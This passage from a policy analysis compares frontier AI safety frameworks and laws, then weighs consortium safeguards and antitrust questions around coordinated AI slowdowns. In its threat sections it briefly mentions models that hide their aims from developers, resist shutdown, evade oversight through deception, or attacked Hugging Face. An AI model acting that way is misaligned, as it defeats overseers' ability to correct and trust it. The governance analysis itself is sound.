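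Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This turned a practice of three companies into a public promise by many more, including Chinese ones. But companies could easily ignore the promise. In late 2025, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, listed policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.

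The Frontier Model Forum helped turn these policies into shared guidance. In November 2024 it published a brief on what a safety framework should contain, followed by technical reports on thresholds, testing and safeguards. The Forum's members had written the first frameworks, so a company that followed the Forum's advice was partly following those members' existing practice.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Companies, civil society groups and independent experts commented on its drafts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic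 risk and to follow it.

Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform both sets of rules. The resemblance supports this, but METR, the Seoul signatories and the Forum could make the same claim. Regulation later influenced guidance for companies, too. METR (2025) released a free template for safety frameworks that draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies.

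Lawmakers also changed what they borrowed. California defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic's original damage threshold was hundreds of times higher.

### The threats in each document

The threats show more variety than the structure.

| Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
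|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only in early thoughts on later levels | Yes, as self-replication | No |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | Yes, under autonomy | Yes, as persuasion |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes, as autonomy | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
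| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | For research only | No |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | As a source of other risks | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's rivals were the first to set thresholds for some threats. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had one for automated AI research before Anthropic added its own in October 2024. A model able to do such research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to make it safe. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, to its safety policy. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the policy's September 2025 revision covered models that might resist being shut down.

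Google had a written policy on deceptive models seven months before it gave the Coalition for Secure AI a risk map with no clear place for such models. The map came from Google's security work and the policy from its AI laboratory, so the omission may reflect a division of labour inside the company rather than ignorance of the threat.

Manipulation has been the least stable category. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but dropped it from the tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Three months later the EU Code brought it back by making harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI then included it in its framework for regulators, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

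Other harms have no threshold in any of these documents. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded damage that AI causes indirectly through broader changes in society, though it acknowledged that such damage was important. Critics point to AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality, and to its use by police, armies and surveillance agencies. The companies knew about at least some of the neglected harms, because the voluntary commitments that seven of them made to the White House in July 2023 also covered bias and discrimination. The EU Code partly addresses the criticism by requiring signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists. But they don't have to set a threshold for, say, mass unemployment unless they decide that their model poses that risk.

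### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its safety policy by July 2026. Some revisions added detail, such as the March 2025 change that split the threshold for automated AI research into two. Others made the policy easier to satisfy. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's change log, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but a company that writes its own rules can narrow them just before they apply.

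The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the strict matching of capabilities to safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

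Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could on its own achieve the security planned for later levels.

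Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also describes how the old promise affected people inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he concluded that the promise was distorting its judgement of risk. He led the rewrite of the policy, so he is defending his own work, though he also takes some blame for the original design.

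In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI accepted that honesty about constraints was better than promises nobody would keep, but also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

There is little sign that they did. Less than two months later, Google DeepMind kept its critical capability levels and added a set of tracked capability levels. OpenAI still prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

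But these companies, which had imitated Anthropic, had already left themselves room to relax their commitments before Anthropic changed its own. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its use of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. METR had suggested such an exception in 2023, provided that any company using it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also allowed for revisions if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

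Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down, but it can still pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, it announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next frontier model, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it.

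### Whether the law kept what Anthropic dropped

| Part of the 2023 policy | Anthropic since February 2026 | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published framework | Kept | Public summary where necessary | Required |
| Thresholds | Mostly recommendations for the industry | Required, but the developer sets them | The developer must describe its own |
| Particular safeguards at each threshold | Mostly recommendations for the industry | Mostly the developer's choice | The developer's choice |
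| No progress without adequate safeguards | No longer a promise to act alone | Required if risk is unacceptable | Not required |

The EU Code comes closest to preserving the old promise. Signatories must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, and said it had long championed the Code's principles. A signatory can therefore have a duty in Europe that it has dropped from its own policy.

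The duty is weaker than it looks, because each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. It may also recreate the problem Karnofsky described, since a company that can't release a model with unacceptable risks has a reason to judge its model's risks acceptable. But here a regulator can question the company's reasoning, and competitors that sign the Code face the same rule, so an honest company has less to lose. Companies can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

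California requires a developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers have been willing to require a policy but haven't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. He thinks it is much easier for them to require what companies already do.

The threshold requirement is the most plausible case of harmful entrenchment. Europe adopted it seven months before Anthropic announced that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. OpenAI has the same difficulty and acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has one. Still, the Code lets developers supplement capability levels with risk estimates and other measures, so they don't have to repeat Anthropic's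 original approach. No one has demonstrated a better method, either. Anthropic's risk reports are one candidate, but the company has been publishing them for less than a year.

Individual companies' wording can also pass into legal documents. In 2023, OpenAI's top category for cyberattacks covered any model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, though OpenAI called its definitions speculative. Its framework for regulators uses almost the same sentence, but replaces all software with "many hardened real-world critical systems". Anthropic likewise kept a system of tiers in the framework it wrote for California. Both companies reused their own work, and neither has to use the other's.

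In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments should have the power to block dangerous AI releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks in the proposal: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and automated AI research. All four were already in company policies by 2024. If lawmakers accepted the proposal, they would give legal force to a list the companies drew up, but companies would no longer have the final say over releasing a model.

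### What policy experts thought about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* about how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the Seoul summit, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

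The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in ten, and control of information in nine. The status of technology executives and experts and the role of the media each came up in seven.

Wei and colleagues cite the Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' commitments to the White House as examples of agenda-setting. One think-tank executive thought that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. A consortium's founder gets the same advantage when a regulator adopts its framework.

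Most of the experts were more worried about weak regulation than about rules that keep out competitors, and only three discussed how regulation affects competition. That fits what happened later in California, where the law requires companies to have a policy but lets them decide how strict it is. However, most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also caution that setting an agenda isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be useful.

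The study records what experts believed, so it can't measure how much any company changed a law. Wei and colleagues chose some interviewees for convenience or through personal referrals. They also showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the EU Code and SB 53 existed.

### Did the evidence lead everyone to the same place?

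Companies might have similar policies because they were looking at the same facts, not because of entrenchment. Similarly, several doctors may independently recommend the same treatment because they all read the evidence correctly.

The list of threats gives this explanation some support. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, companies promised the White House that they would test for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for self-replication. By the November summit, OpenAI was planning to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. Anthropic can't have been the source of a list that governments and companies were using before its policy came out.

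But in 2023 companies had mostly forecasts to work from. Anthropic believed that its own model and other leading ones didn't yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, so nobody had an accident or a clearly dangerous model to learn from. The forecasts came from a fairly small group who often advised one another. METR, for instance, was consulting with several parties on these policies while it helped Anthropic write one. Two companies that ask the same adviser can end up with the same list without copying each other, even if the adviser is wrong.

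The evidence has since become stronger for some threats than for others. Project Glasswing's results and the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face showed that companies had been right to track cyberattacks and loss of control since 2023. Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous in early 2026, yet every document in the table that specifies any threats includes them. This may be sensible caution, since a single successful attack could kill a great many people, but the documents agree on this threat without clear results to support it.

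Evidence that the structure worked explains its spread less well. Its first important trial came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, 20 months after publishing the policy. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar structures, and the Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds, so they couldn't have been responding to proof that thresholds worked. They may have found the idea persuasive in itself, since biology laboratories already used a similar system for germs, or they may have wanted a policy quickly and used the one available.

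How companies respond as they learn which parts of their safety policies work will be a useful sign. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose founders include the three companies that published the first of these policies, will have to decide what its release tests should look for. If it tests only for the threats already on those companies' lists, it will be hard to tell whether the companies looked for other threats and found none, or didn't look.

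## Rules that limit a founder's control

A consortium can adopt rules that make its founder's choices easier to change or abandon. Each of the eight safeguards below counters one premise of the entrenchment argument, so a group that maintains a protocol may need different safeguards from one that maintains a list of risks.

| Safeguard | Premise it attacks | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced voting and recusal | The rules let the founder protect its text | Bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute |
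| Independent editors | The founder's text becomes the base text | QUIC at the IETF |
| Two independent implementations | The founder's choices fit the founder better | The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |
| Rules stated as outcomes | The founder's choices fit the founder better | The payment card standard |
| Patent pledges | Leaving becomes costly | W3C and OASIS Open |
| Published crosswalks | Leaving becomes costly | The Coalition for Secure AI |
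| Right to fork | Leaving becomes costly | Node.js |
| Scheduled expiry and review | The rules let the founder protect its text | The US National Electrical Code |

### Votes and editors

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits standards bodies in the United States. Its due-process rules require these bodies to be open to affected parties, respond to objections, hear appeals and balance the interests on the voting committee. For safety standards, the traditional test of balance is that no single interest, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats.

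On the earlier example committee of fifteen, that cap would give AI developers at most five seats. If a change needs two thirds of the votes, six members can block it, so the developers would need an ally. Under OASIS Open's special majority rule, four no votes are enough, so the developers could block any change by themselves. A cap on seats therefore does little unless the voting rule also stops the capped group from blocking changes alone.

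The balanced committee also needs the authority to make the final decision. In the conduit case, the steel companies lost before an expert panel and then packed an annual meeting that was open to anyone who joined. Companies can also be hard to classify. Microsoft develops models, sells other companies' models and uses both in its products, so it could plausibly sit on the committee as either a developer or a user.

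Nobody appears to have measured whether balanced committees change founders' texts more often than unbalanced ones. Balancing a committee by paying for five members who couldn't otherwise afford to attend would cost $250,000 a year, based on the 2002 figure of $50,000 a year for taking part in a standards body. It would cost more at today's prices.

Recusal means a member with a direct stake in a decision stands aside. It suits narrow rulings, such as whether a competitor's filter counts as the required control, and it would have kept a rival's executive out of the boiler-code affair. It is much less practical for writing the standard, because if every AI developer stood aside, few people would be left who know how companies train large models.

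An independent editor can reduce the founder's informal control, because the editor turns the group's decisions into wording. The editors of the main QUIC standard worked at Mozilla and Fastly, although the one at Fastly had previously worked on QUIC at Google. The group rewrote most of Google's mechanisms, but the new encryption standard and wider uses gave it reasons to do so regardless of who the editors were. If 44 members split the cost of a $220,000-a-year editor equally, each would pay $5,000 a year. The editor would need time to learn why the founder made its choices, and would probably have to ask the founder.

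### Showing that other companies can use the text

The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it grants its highest grade of standard. W3C also looks for independent implementations before it approves a web standard. In 2010 it stopped work on Web SQL Database, a way for websites to store data in a browser, because every interested browser maker had used the same database program. The rule kept one program's quirks from becoming a web standard, but it also left developers without an official version of a feature that already worked in several browsers.

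A safety consortium could ask two companies with different systems to apply a proposed control and publish the results. If the control were easy to satisfy only on the founder's cloud service, the second company would find out before the consortium approved it. The trial could take months. The IETF's similar requirement applies at its highest grade, which few standards reach because companies are content to build on the lower one, so a consortium would have to require the trial before its first approval.

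Rules stated as outcomes let each company choose its own safeguard. The payment card standard's customised approach does this, but its assessors have to devise a new test for each company. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance requirements, and over the next decade builders put up tens of thousands of homes that let in water. Weak inspection and unsuitable materials contributed, so the wording of the rules wasn't the only cause.

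An outcome rule works well for requiring that an AI agent never send private data without approval, because an assessor can try to make the agent do it. It works badly for requiring that a model not deceive its testers, because no test can reliably establish that yet and the assessor would have to rely heavily on the developer's own account.

### Making it cheaper to leave

W3C's patent policy gives members of a working group 150 days from the first public draft to name any essential patents they won't license for free. They must license the rest without royalties. This early deadline protects companies building products better than IBM's escape clause in Bluetooth, which came at version 0.9, when other companies had already started spending money on products.

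The Coalition for Secure AI could extend its members' patent promise to research papers and checklists. That would add almost no delay, since members could sign the wider promise when they join. But a company with valuable patents might stay away or take its framework to a less demanding host.

Crosswalks also take little effort to produce, and the Coalition already publishes them. They would expose more of a founder's omissions if each one listed the entries in other frameworks that had no match. A bank's security team could then see a missing heading without anyone having to win a vote.

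The right to fork can change a founder's behaviour even if the fork doesn't last. Joyent, a cloud computing company, controlled Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. In December 2014 several of the main contributors to Node.js, frustrated by slow releases and Joyent's control, started a rival version called io.js. Joyent then helped set up an independent foundation, and the two versions merged in September 2015.

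That fork succeeded because people who knew how to maintain the software left together. In a safety consortium, the people with the most expertise may work for the founder. An open licence also doesn't give departing members the incident database, so the charter would have to entitle them to a copy.

### Putting the text back to a vote

ANSI requires its accredited bodies to revise, reaffirm or withdraw each standard, normally within five years. Regular review helped plastic conduit get into the electrical code, but a review changes little if the old text stays whenever members disagree. In the earlier example, nine of fifteen members wanted to replace the founder's four-part structure but needed ten votes, and they would still need ten at every review.

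Suppose instead that the text expired unless two thirds renewed it. The nine could refuse to renew the founder's structure, but the other six could block a replacement, leaving the group with no text. A better rule would let a simple majority choose between the old structure and one replacement.

An expiry date can also end a useful arrangement by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

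### What antitrust law requires of a safety standard

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. Courts judge most standard-setting under the more lenient rule of reason, which considers an agreement's actual effects on competition. Hovenkamp explains that someone challenging a standard has to show that the group has market power and that the standard limits competition on price or quality. A group that covers a whole industry usually has market power.

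For the second, he points to *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators. The court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's standards because they gave manufacturers reasonable requirements in advance and gave states criteria for their own rules. A company whose product failed had to show that the foundation had discriminated against it, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

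Courts defer to expert committees that follow a fair process. A 2004 law adds some protection for standards bodies that are open and balanced and offer appeals. If they notify the government of their work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The law doesn't extend that protection to the companies taking part, so a founder that misuses the process still risks triple damages.

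Antitrust law gives a founder good reasons to accept balanced voting, but it does little to correct a framework that leaves out a threat. A company can sue if a test unfairly excludes its product. If a list of risks omits deceptive models, no seller has necessarily lost anything, and the people at risk probably have no antitrust claim.

Hovenkamp argues that a properly constructed standards body is a better response to AI's dangers than legislation, which he considers too political and too slow. He thinks such a body could get its members to agree not to deploy products it had found unsafe, and that insurers could add pressure by refusing to cover those products. But he rejects a bare agreement to slow innovation, because he argues that profit-seeking competitors would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best one for society.

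His distinction is sensible, but a test can have the same effect as an agreement to slow down. If three labs set a release test that takes six months to pass, they have delayed one another's models without agreeing on a date. The courts' deference to experts would also help a founder whose test looked reasonable but suited its own models.

### Whether AI companies need an exemption

The labs' main argument for an antitrust exemption is that legal uncertainty stops their researchers from talking to one another. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that company lawyers can't quickly tell an engineer whether a call to a competitor is legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and they often take months to review a specific proposal. The Law Reform Institute,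 whose members wrote the article, advised the sponsors of a bill that would create an exemption.

Their best example is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify Chinese distillation campaigns but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". One countermeasure would be to limit a new model to trusted customers for a while. If three labs have similar models and only two limit access, a foreign lab can copy the third lab's model. Each lab therefore gains little from delaying wider release alone, but an agreement to delay together could look like an illegal restriction of output.

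Companies might want to give the government more time to examine a model before release, but a lab that did this alone would lose sales to its competitors. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI safety talks doubt that it is needed and question the motives of the companies requesting it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and favour giving the talks a proper structure until Washington leads. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

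An agreement among leading labs to slow down deserves suspicion when the labs also press lawmakers to impose their release tests on everyone. If the labs only agree to slow down, a company outside the agreement can catch up. If their tests also become law, that company has to slow down too. Either measure might be reasonable by itself, but together they could protect the labs from competition.

Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted a long history of companies setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation might address safety within existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its contributors' reluctance is more telling than that of a group that usually favours strict enforcement.

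Agency guidance, their preferred remedy, doesn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust shouldn't block the sharing of cyber threat information, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 law.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect companies that exchange information or help to deal with listed AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit a model to reduce those risks. Companies would have to prove that they acted only for that purpose. Before a coordinated delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict. The department wouldn't have to approve the plan, but it could ask a court to stop it.

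The bill's list of risks includes AI that evades oversight through deception, a danger with no clear place in the Coalition for Secure AI's Risk Map. The list doesn't cover manipulation or mass unemployment.

Two details of the bill could help a founder. The government would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether a delay matched the stated danger. The bill's protection for sharing information also explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but its protection for coordinated delays doesn't list these exclusions. Companies would still have to prove their purpose in court if sued, though a competitor might struggle to bring a case about an agreement it couldn't see.

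*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. *S. 5105 (119th)* (PolicySoup, 2026) shows that the separate bill, introduced on 23 July, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. No later step was evident by early December.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced what subscribers get for their money. The complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

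Executives' support for the same policy is fairly weak evidence of a deal, because they can support it without promising one another anything. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that work needn't wait for an exemption. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court hadn't certified a class of subscribers by 3 October. No ruling was evident by early December. Even a weak case may make company lawyers more cautious.

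The argument for an antitrust exemption is much stronger for coordinated delays than for writing standards. The Coalition for Secure AI and the Frontier Model Forum have published guidance for years without one. An exemption broad enough to cover their standards would also weaken the threat of antitrust liability, which helped to reverse the exclusion of plastic conduit.

### The White House accord and seats for the public

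On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord that contains the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, accept independent audits and have a board committee review reports on their internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

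Duball describes the accord's audit requirements as broad, so the audits' effect depends largely on what the auditors examine. An auditor could limit a founder's control by reporting that the founder's safeguards don't work. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework won't challenge the choices in that framework.

Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a legitimate system of AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable, but that executives and officials are making the decisions in private. She describes the accord as something like a soft antitrust waiver, because it approves regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The administration could still threaten to enforce antitrust law against cooperation it dislikes, and its approval wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

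Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that Americans want independent standards, but it doesn't show who should represent the public. A consumer group, a trade union and a patients' organisation could each claim a seat and disagree about how to use it.

Affected people have the best claim to a seat on a committee that decides which harms count, because the company members may lose nothing by leaving a harm out. Affected people's representatives need money for staff as well as a vote. A consortium could also let anyone propose a missing risk and require the committee to publish a response with its reasons. This would give outsiders evidence of who rejected a proposal and why, which most of the AI cases so far lack.

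### When a government adopts the text

None of the eight safeguards prevents auditors and lawmakers from copying a founder's choices. But when governments adopt a founder's promises, they can restrain the founder by holding it to commitments it later weakens. For example, the EU Code still requires a response to unacceptable risk, even though Anthropic has dropped its promise to hold back on its own.

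When a US federal agency writes a private standard into a regulation, it has to cite a particular edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends the rule. Some workplace safety regulations still cite standards from the 1960s. The law could therefore continue to require a founder's design after the consortium had replaced it.

Governments can reduce this danger by requiring an outcome, accepting several frameworks that achieve it and setting a date to review the requirement. They can also let outsiders comment before the rules are final. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays a report that the White House gave the frontier labs its draft safety standards for feedback, but no public draft was available by the end of that month. The labs could therefore object to a bad category while it was still easy to change, before the public could see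 the draft.

### Keeping up with AI

Open procedures are slow, and Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that democratic accountability often delays decisions. The IETF standards that Simcoe studied took about two years on average, and a lab that released a major model every three months would release eight in that time. If attackers discover a new way to hijack AI agents, imperfect advice from the founder within a week could prevent more harm than advice from a balanced committee two years later.

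The parts of a framework that matter most for entrenchment, such as which threats belong in scope, don't change every month, so a consortium can take longer to decide them. When it needs to act quickly, as with advice on a particular attack, it can publish first and hold the full debate later. GIFCT created special hashes within days of the Christchurch attack, and the National Fire Protection Association can make interim amendments to its codes between editions.

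A safety consortium could review urgent guidance for seven days, publish it as provisional and let it expire after a year unless a balanced committee confirmed it by simple majority. The provisional period should be short because companies will start building around the text before the vote. Auditors shouldn't certify anyone against the guidance until the vote, or people who have paid for training in the founder's draft will defend it.

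Patent pledges, open licences and fixed review dates add almost no delay, since members can agree to them in the charter. Crosswalks can follow a few weeks after the text, and an independent editor mainly needs time to learn the subject. Balanced voting and trials by two companies take longer, so they fit better at the confirmation stage. Trials are most useful for protocols, tests and thresholds. Outcome rules may be quick to write, but they leave assessors with more work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI hasn't launched, so its founders can write the quickest of these safeguards into its charter before anyone has invested in its tests.
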